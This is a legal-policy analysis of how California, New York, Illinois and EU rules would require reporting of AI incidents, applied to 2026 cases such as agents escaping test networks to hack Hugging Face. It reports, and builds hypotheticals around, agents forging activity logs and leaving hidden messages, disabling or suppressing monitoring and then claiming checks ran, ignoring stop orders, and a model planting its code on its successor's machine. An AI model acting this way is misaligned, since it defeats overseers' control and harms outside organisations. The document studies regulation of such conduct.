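The category covers only deception of the developer. A bank's trading agent that hides its losses from the bank's risk managers would fall outside it, because the agent has deceived a user. The definition of catastrophic risk, however, covers evasion of either the developer or the user.

In July 2025 the category had no condition about risk, so any deception of this kind outside a designed test was reportable, even if the model was weak and the lie was small. The enacted condition reuses the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the developer has to judge whether the episode shows that a catastrophe of that size has become materially more likely.

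Whether an incident must be reported will depend more on the model's abilities than on the trick it used. A forged log entry matters little if the model can barely write a working program, but if the model can break into well-defended networks, the same forgery shows that the developer's monitoring may not work on a system able to do serious damage.

A large developer can use its own safety framework and risk assessments to judge whether an episode materially increased catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. The developer must also send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. If an episode was serious enough to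 change one of those assessments, the company will find it hard to argue that the risk did not materially increase. However, no authority has adopted this test, and smaller developers do not have to publish a framework or file the summaries.

### The exception for evaluations

SB 53's deception category covers only behavior "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." The other three categories have no such exception, so a developer must report an injury caused by loss of control of a model even if the injury happens during a test.

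The exception is narrow even for deception. "This behavior" refers back to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, so the exception covers only tests designed to elicit that conduct. Most tests have other purposes, such as measuring how well a model writes software or finds security flaws. If a model tampers with the monitoring during a programming test and then covers its tracks, the exception does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. A press account that treats everything in testing as exempt overstates the exception.

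Researchers often stage situations in which a model could cheat, so that they can find the behaviour before the model is widely used. The committee's September analysis describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. Without the exception, companies would have to report every result of that kind, which would give them a reason to run fewer such experiments.

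It is harder to tell whether the exception covers a test with several purposes, such as a hacking exercise in which the developer also watches for cheating. The word "designed" suggests that what matters is what the testers planned, so a company should not be able to claim the exception afterwards for a test planned for another purpose. If the plan was vague, the test's purpose will still be open to dispute.

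It is also unclear how the reporting rule applies when a model leaves the test. For example, researchers might tempt a model with a fake password file, and the model might find a real flaw, reach the company's live network and delete the record of its access. The company could argue that all of this happened in the context of the evaluation. A better reading is that the deletion fell outside it, because the researchers designed the test to elicit tampering with staged controls, and the live network's monitoring was not one of them. After the incidents of 2026, companies may well have to answer this question.

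### What the EU rules cover

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act lists four results that make an event a serious incident. Neither loss of control nor the theft of weights is among them, so a loss of control is reportable only if it leads to one of the four, such as a death or serious harm to property.

The definition is still broader than California's. It sets no $1 billion minimum for property damage, and an indirect link between the malfunction and the harm is enough. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts without any physical or financial damage, and it is the only one of the four results whose wording mentions neither "serious" nor death. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so a provider might have a serious incident to report if an agent got around its restrictions and read thousands of patients' medical files, even if the agent changed nothing and nobody lost money.

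It is uncertain how serious such a breach must be. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and that industry has complained about the confusion. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidelines on serious incidents that September, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that they cover only high-risk AI systems under Article 73, not the duty that Article 55 places on providers of general-purpose models.

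The two duties are easy to confuse because both use the definition in Article 3(49). Article 73 applies to companies that provide finished AI systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, these companies report to national market surveillance authorities, while the makers of general-purpose models report mainly to the AI Office. If a hospital's triage product contained a general-purpose model and gave fatal advice, the product's provider and the model's maker might eventually have to report the same death to different authorities.

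The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act was originally due to start in August 2026, according to the law firm Jones Walker. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the act from most of those duties, so one could argue that it still began in August 2026. Even so, it would have little practical effect while the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are on hold.

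The Code of Practice has the fullest treatment of loss of control for general-purpose models. It makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is the closest any text in the four regimes comes to a definition. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* quotes a Commission press release from before the Code that named loss of control as a systemic risk providers must assess and reduce.

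But that description belongs to the Code's rules on assessing risk, which require a signatory to work out how a loss of control could happen and show that the risk is acceptable. The Code's schedule for incident reports has no entry for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the harm caused and the people affected among the things signatories must report, which also suggests that the Code's drafters expected someone to have been harmed.

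A loss of control without death, damage or disruption is usually not reportable in the EU. Apart from the fundamental-rights cases, the main exception is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which includes a model copying out its own weights and probably also a model breaking into someone else's network. The Code also sets a lower bar than California for linking an incident to the model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure if they reasonably suspect that their model caused it.

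The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify a model's risks, but does not require them to report near misses. A near miss that suggests those risks have become unacceptable is also a ground for reviewing the company's whole safety framework. If the review leads to changes, the company must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, and explain what changed and why. The AI Office could therefore learn of a serious near miss from a revised document some time after the event.

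### Two incidents under each law

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model as a coding agent on its own systems. During an ordinary job, a monitoring program keeps blocking one of the agent's commands. The agent turns the program off, finishes the job and writes in its summary that all the usual checks ran. An engineer discovers this two days later. No data has left the company and nobody has been hurt.

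In California, only the deception category could apply. The false summary is a deceptive technique aimed at the developer, the monitoring belonged to the developer, and this was not a test. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer should report if its own assessments show that the model could carry out major cyberattacks, but need not if the model has no such abilities. If the agent had disclosed in its summary that it had turned off the monitor, the developer would have no duty to report, even though it would have gone the same two days without monitoring.

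Suppose an operator at the same company orders an agent to stop sorting old files, and the agent continues for an hour until somebody cuts the power to its server. It sorts the files correctly and damages nothing. On the narrow reading, the operator may not have lost control, since cutting the power worked. Whether they did makes no difference, because nobody was injured. The deception category does not apply either, because the agent concealed nothing. If it had replied that it was shutting down and then continued, the analysis would be the same as for the false summary.

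The company's failed stop command does not by itself violate SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* notes that the act requires neither a shutdown capability nor real-time monitoring. The committee's July amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but the enacted list of what a safety framework must describe does not include this.

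| Text | Agent turns off monitoring and conceals it | Agent ignores a stop order for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Report | No report, unless the extra hour cost money |
| SB 53 as enacted; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Report only if the risk of catastrophe materially increased | No report |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Report if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Report if it showed an increased risk of critical harm |
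| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | No report | No report |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably no report, unless it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | No report, but relevant to the company's risk assessment |

Only New York's original text might have required the company to report the ignored stop order if no one had been harmed. Its definition depended on increased risk rather than injury, and its list of events included a critical failure of technical controls, which could well cover a stop command that doesn't work.

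### The dispute over near misses

Both invented incidents are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The best-known argument for reporting near misses comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Within two years the US government had set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA still runs.

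Developers train their models with similar methods, so if one company's model ignores stop commands, another company's model may well do the same. The Code of Practice expects signatories to consider near misses involving "similar models", which would include other companies' models. But a company is unlikely to hear of a rival's near miss unless it appears in the press, a research paper or a public database, and the rival has no reason to publish it.

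Reports of near misses would also give legislators evidence they lack. The committee acknowledged in its September analysis that experts disagree about the danger from deceptive or uncontrolled AI, partly because there is little evidence, and that the troubling behaviour it described came from research settings. SB 53 adds little to that evidence. Its deception category excludes tests designed to produce deception, and its loss-of-control category excludes real events in which nobody was injured. The act encourages voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold, but not about near misses involving frontier models.

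The argument for reporting a theft before it hurts anyone also applies to loss of control, and a model that is no longer under control may be running in thousands of copies at once.

The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is that the authority would receive too many trivial ones. Agents often misread instructions, skip steps or keep working after someone tells them to stop. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and one in ten thousand ignored a stop command, it would have a hundred events to report every day. The trigger in the July version of SB 53 was so loose that an agent that ignored a stop command and added $40 to a customer's cloud bill would arguably have caused a critical safety incident. Companies that monitored their models most closely would also report the most incidents and look the worst, which could discourage monitoring.

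This objection is strong against a duty to report every near miss, but much weaker against a duty to report only dangerous ones. The legislature already requires developers to report deception only when it involves materially increased catastrophic risk. If the same condition applied to loss of control, a developer would have to report a model with advanced hacking abilities that ignored a stop command, but not a customer-service bot that did the same. Large developers could count the minor events in the summaries they already send to Cal OES. Because only a few companies develop frontier models, a small office could probably keep up with the serious cases. Nobody has yet published figures on how many reports the existing triggers produce, and Cal OES's first annual summary is not due until January 2027.

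The developer would still decide whether a near miss had materially increased the risk, and it would usually prefer to conclude that it had not. A fixed list of events, such as any disabling of security monitoring on live systems, would leave less to the developer's judgment but produce more reports of trivial events. Another option is to require companies to keep records of the near misses they decide not to report, so that an official could check those decisions later. The Code of Practice recognises the need for such records, noting that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company realises that it has had a serious incident.

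## How the rules applied to the incidents of 2026

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests. California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the most serious incident to the state. OpenAI told the European Commission about it, and lawyers still disagree over whether the AI Act required this. New York and Illinois copied California's reporting triggers, so the California officials' answers are a fair guide to which incidents will be reported to those two states from January.

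### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test network. They left it, concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

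The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it published an account and said that it had gone to the police, but it still did not know whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI dates its own discovery to 20 July. It announced the next day that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

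A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without naming them. The European Commission was one authority that knew. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned online report, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public". The Financial Express also reported that day that they had briefed the Commission. If the official was right, the Commission heard about the Hugging Face incident within about a day of OpenAI discovering it.

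That is quick only if OpenAI really made the discovery on 20 July. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If someone at the company understood in May what that activity was, the delay was about two months. Outside researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, to whom OpenAI gave access, could not determine whether anyone had, because they had agreed to look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident.

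### The answer from Cal OES

The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local's account of the hearing does not include his reasons, so his answer is worth checking against each of the act's four categories.

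Snow was clearly right about the categories that depend on harm. Nothing public suggests that the agents took or altered the weights of a frontier model, and a theft of weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. Loss of control has the same condition, and nobody was hurt, so it doesn't matter whether the term is read broadly or narrowly. OpenAI probably did lose control, at least on the broad reading, since its agents did damage with nobody directing them. This is less clear on the narrow reading, because OpenAI's staff might have been able to stop the agents had they known what was happening.

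The catastrophic-risk category comes a little closer to fitting. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, which describes what happened well, but nobody has suggested harm anywhere near the act's thresholds.

The deception category is harder for Cal OES. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Forging a log that OpenAI's staff rely on is a very clear case of deceiving the developer. The act's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED nevertheless wrote that the act excludes this kind of evaluation, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to events outside an evaluation.

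So the answer depends on whether the forged logs demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a good argument that they did, because the models could find unknown flaws and break into a well-run technology company, hundreds of them worked together, and OpenAI did not notice for days. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to do well on a test, and that the forgery did not make a catastrophe more likely, since the models were just as capable before it.

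The act does not settle what "increased" risk should be compared with, and no court has ruled on it. If "increased" means higher than the developer had previously assessed, the episode almost certainly qualifies. If it means higher than the risk would have been without the deception, OpenAI has a better case that the episode does not qualify.

Snow gave his answer about two weeks before METR and Redwood published, so he may not have known about the logs. Cal OES did not change its position afterwards. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but doesn't address the question about deception. The agency's view does not bind a court or the Attorney General, who enforces the act. Bonta's lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, and he can win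 on either without showing that OpenAI should have filed a report.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly because a company tells the state nothing when it decides an event falls below the threshold, so officials can't see how it reached that decision. In this case, officials learned the facts only because Hugging Face caught the intruders and OpenAI then admitted responsibility.

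### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 had "multiple state pathways" that could have triggered it. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53 since the veto, and that the new law was designed to change as threats did.

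Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty. SB 1047 would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General about any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a very costly cyberattack. The incident had to happen in one of several listed ways. One was a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Another was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a test network that let hundreds of agents out seems a clear example.

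SB 1047 would still have left OpenAI to decide whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk, much as SB 53's deception category does. But SB 1047 did not require an injury or deception. The attack itself would have been the incident, so OpenAI could not have argued that the forged logs were a minor detail. New York's legislature used nearly the same list in the first RAISE Act, so the state would probably have learned of such an attack too if Governor Hochul had kept the original wording.

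Another critic of the veto, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the audits and safety obligations in SB 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents. He may be right, but this is an argument for audits and has little bearing on reporting.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's agents also left traces on two smaller sites that spring. The first was DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents, according to an EFE report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit flaws in the site. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, counted 14,666 edits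 to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

Reuters reported the hijacking on 4 September. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent a report about it, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that the arrival date was the one detail that mattered for the AI Act, which requires providers to report "without undue delay".

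The second site was RubyGems, a public library of code written in the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report.

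Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German wiki incident, which contradicts Reuters. The accounts may differ because Regnier, as quoted by EFE, confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI but did not say which incident it described. A journalist who had just asked about the wiki would naturally assume he meant that one. If he meant the report on Hugging Face, then OpenAI had formally reported only one of the three events, and Euractiv was right. Nobody has published the report, so it is still unclear which account is correct.

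In either version, OpenAI treated similar incidents differently, and there are several possible reasons. Euractiv suspected that the company read the word "serious" narrowly. The Hugging Face incident seems to have been OpenAI's worst known one, and the act does not make clear how bad an event has to be to count as serious. This explanation fits best if the wiki incident went unreported.

If OpenAI did report the wiki, it most likely left out RubyGems because it did not accept that anything had gone wrong there. Downloading from a public library is normal use. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt to exploit a flaw probably falls short of the "serious cybersecurity breach" that signatories of the Code of Practice must report. But on DseWiki, anyone could see thousands of altered pages, and the site was German, so the link to Europe was obvious. That would make OpenAI's choice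 legally defensible, although the defence still relies on OpenAI's own account of what its agents did, and outsiders found the incident before the company disclosed it.

Publicity may also have mattered. The Commission confirmed a report about the wiki only after a major news agency described the hijacking, and it spoke about RubyGems a week after the researchers published. A formal report on RubyGems may have followed since.

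Under the AI Act's own definition, neither event looks much like a serious incident. The only listed result that might apply is serious harm to property, and defacing a dormant wiki hardly fits that description. The Code's entry for cybersecurity breaches fits the wiki better. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious signatory would have little to lose by reporting it. None of SB 53's categories comes close to covering either site. Nobody was hurt or lost a great deal of money, and without evidence that the agents meant to hide their messages to one another from OpenAI's staff, it is hard to call those messages deception of the company.

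### Whether the AI Act reaches internal tests

The incidents also exposed a more basic disagreement about the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that lawmakers and lawyers could not say how this applied to a model that escapes from a closed test and then affects real systems.

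Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public on 14 October, after the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said that its drafters had never foreseen agents escaping during tests, and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. In August, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy had similarly concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack likely falls outside the act's reporting rules because of Article 2(8).

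The Commission takes the opposite view. An official told Euronews anonymously that it would not enforce the act during testing, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Regnier had already said much the same on the record. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP story in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying that the Commission can enforce the act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the internal market. He was answering four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations on the act. They had warned that it does not apply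 to research, testing or development and leaves Europeans unprotected.

Benifei, one of the act's negotiators, reads the exemption more broadly than the Commission does. He has a political reason to point to gaps, since he wants the EU to revive the AI liability rules it abandoned, but he also knows what the text was meant to do.

There are several arguments that the Hugging Face attack was still reportable. The simplest, made by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, is that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider already had a duty to report serious incidents. The exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, so it could not cover tests of a model that was already there. OpenAI might answer that the version under test, with its filters off, was not the product it sold, but this reply is weak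 because the rules concern the model itself and the filters are a layer around it.

This argument works for the Hugging Face incident, but it makes the duty to report depend on which models happened to be in the test. If every agent in July had run on the unreleased model, the attack would have been just as bad, but the argument would have failed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

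It is difficult to argue that the escape turned the exercise into testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. The act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather reliable data. The drafters had in mind planned trials with real users, whereas the testers neither planned this attack nor knew about it.

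The Commission's own argument is based on effects. It argues that the exemption protects testing, and that breaking into another company is no longer testing, whatever the people in charge believed they were running. This fits the exemption's purpose, since lawmakers wanted to leave research free and had no reason to excuse its damage to outsiders. But Article 2(8) ends the exemption when a company puts a model on the market and contains no condition about effects, so a court would have to read one into the text.

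The reporting duty in Article 55 also gives the Commission some support. It applies to providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers because of the models they sell. The clause does not expressly require that the incident involve one of those models, so the Commission can argue that a provider must also report incidents involving its other models. Scannell's side can reply that the exemption applies first and removes the testing of an unreleased model from the whole act, including Article 55.

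The dispute is less urgent for companies that signed the Code of Practice. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and so committed to reporting security incidents. This commitment also covers unreleased models. But the Commission enforces the act, not the Code. If the act does not apply to a test, the AI Office could object that a signatory had broken its commitment, but would have trouble fining it.

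So far nobody has had to settle the question, because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and has not publicly denied that it had to. Euronews wrote that the AI Office had found the documents the companies "voluntarily" disclosed insufficient, which may mean that the companies did not think they were obliged to disclose them. But when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, was asked in Lisbon on 9 November whether the two companies had reported incidents of this kind as the act requires, she said yes, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

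The reports had not given Virkkunen enough information, however. On 6 November the AI Office had sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had since changed, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She also said that they must report every incident, but the act requires them to report only serious ones. This difference may explain why she expected more reports than she received.

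### Breaches at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency traced the badly configured tests back to April, so up to three months may have passed before the public was told. According to an official quoted on 31 July, the Commission heard before the public did. Anthropic has signed the Code, and entering systems without permission is a cybersecurity breach, so it had good reason to report the breaches if they were serious. SB 53 did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that the models deceived Anthropic.

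Google followed on 18 September, saying that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The model had mistaken the systems for part of the exercise. This matters for California's deception category, because mistaking a real company for a practice target is not deception. It also makes "loss of control" an awkward label, because the model was doing what its testers had asked, but to the wrong targets. The distinction would matter little to a company whose files were stolen. Google has also signed the Code, but neither Google nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether Google filed a report.

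Meta disclosed that its agents, too, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. Mission Local's September report gives no dates for the access or its discovery. Meta's case would be the most useful test of the EU rules, because Meta has not signed the Code and could rely on both the act's narrower definition and the testing exemption. Officials have not said publicly whether Meta reported the access.

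KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to models escaping, and that silence from Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not prove that none of their models had escaped. Within two months, Google and Meta had also admitted to escapes. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

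According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned losses of control at independent organisations that evaluate models for developers when she spoke to the EU's panel of scientific experts on 9 October. The laws barely consider these evaluators. They are not frontier developers, and usually not providers either, so they have no duty of their own to report. A similar problem arose in October, when the Canadian company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test that Cohere was running. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions the episode. Any duty to report would fall on Alibaba, which made the model but may have known nothing about the incident until Cohere disclosed it.

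The case is different when testers ask a model to escape. In April an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to get out of an isolated system and send a message back. KQED reports that the model did so, then went beyond the request and reached the wider internet. The incident caused no known harm, and calling it a critical safety incident would mostly punish Anthropic for running the test. An authority might want to hear about the actions that went beyond the request, but no regime requires a developer to distinguish them from the escape it asked for.

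### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other incidents

Bot Mutiny lists an incident in which OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government reportedly did not learn of it until weeks after OpenAI did. Inc. Russia reports that Bonta's complaint also names Australian government sites, DseWiki, RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Bonta's office alleges more generally that OpenAI's agents got into government databases holding sensitive health information. No court has tested these allegations.

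None of the four regimes required OpenAI to tell Australia anything, so its delay in doing so broke none of their rules. The American laws require reports only to state agencies. In the EU, a breach of data protection rules can count as a serious incident, but European law does not normally protect Australian patients' records in an Australian database.

Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, and most of the cases had not been public before. Some of the 80 may be trivial, such as an agent fetching a public web page it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI also says that every major laboratory has the same problem. But if the Hugging Face incident fell below California's reporting threshold,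 and officials regard it as the worst of the 80, Cal OES could expect no reports about the others.

A disclosure OpenAI made in early October comes closer to the Californian trigger than the Hugging Face incident did. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports from the complaint that OpenAI said it had discovered that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The agents were not being tested, so the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. Suppressing an alert both hides something from the developer and defeats its monitoring, which is very nearly what the deception category describes.

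Two doubts remain. The wording doesn't make clear whether the agents did this during ordinary work or only showed they could. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, though the opposite conclusion would be hard to justify for a developer with models this capable. OpenAI may have filed a report with Cal OES without the public knowing, since such reports are exempt from the public records law and neither side would have had to announce it.

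The EU rules apply less clearly here. No outsider suffered harm, and the AI Act's recitals treat a model that a company uses only for its internal processes as not yet on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for the next version of ChatGPT might well be essential to a product. Even so, the harms listed in Article 3(49) do not include disabled monitoring that leads to nothing worse.

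### Days from discovery to report

The table measures the time from the developer's own discovery to the first known notice to a public authority. Only the Hugging Face attack has dates precise enough to calculate this. The entries in the California column would be the same for New York and Illinois from January 2027.

| Incident and date of conduct | Developer's discovery | First known notice to an authority | Days | Report required by SB 53? | Report required in the EU? |
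|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI), 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | European Commission, before the announcement of 21 July | At most 1 | No, according to Cal OES; arguable as deception | Yes, according to the Commission; disputed because of the testing exemption |
| DseWiki (OpenAI), 11 May–2 July | Unclear | European Commission, by 7 September according to Reuters; Euractiv says no report | Unclear | No | Arguable under the Code; doubtful under the act alone |
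| RubyGems (OpenAI), May | Unclear | No formal report by 18 September | No report | No | Probably not, if no breach succeeded |
| Three organisations (Anthropic), from April | Unclear | European Commission, before the announcement of 30 July | Unclear | No | Yes under the Code if the breaches were serious; disputed under the act alone |
| Three companies (Google), date unclear | Unclear | Unclear; public announcement on 18 September | Unclear | No | Yes under the Code if the breaches were serious; disputed under the act alone |
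| Outside organisations (Meta), date unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Disputed; Meta has not signed the Code |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI), date unclear | Unclear | Australian government | Reportedly weeks | No | Probably not |
| Agents able to disable monitoring (OpenAI), disclosed in early October | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly, as deception | Probably not |

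## Deadlines and what starts them

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. These periods start from different events, so a company that is still investigating may have missed one deadline before the period for another has begun.

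### The periods in each law

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident "within 15 days of discovering" it, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be days after it discovers the incident.

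The section leaves it unclear whether this emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a developer could read the 24-hour duty as an exception. Both probably apply, because Cal OES has to review incident reports and would otherwise depend on a police department to pass them on. A developer could avoid the question by sending Cal OES a copy of the emergency notice.

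New York's rule is often misdescribed, partly because it changed during negotiations. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor first proposed a 15-day reporting deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours. Under her signing memo, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the 72 hours began when the developer "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred.

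The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that replaced the act's text, requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, lists both starting points in its account of the law that takes effect in January. The 72 hours can therefore start before the developer has determined that an incident occurred, but learning of an event does not start them unless the facts also support a reasonable belief that it was a critical safety incident.

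The text does not specify which starting event governs when they fall on different days, but it makes more sense to count from whichever comes first. A developer could argue that "or" gives it a choice, so that a report within 72 hours of a formal determination is always on time. But a company nearly always has grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a determination, so it could then escape the reasonable-belief test by deliberating. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also supports counting from the earlier event, since it describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

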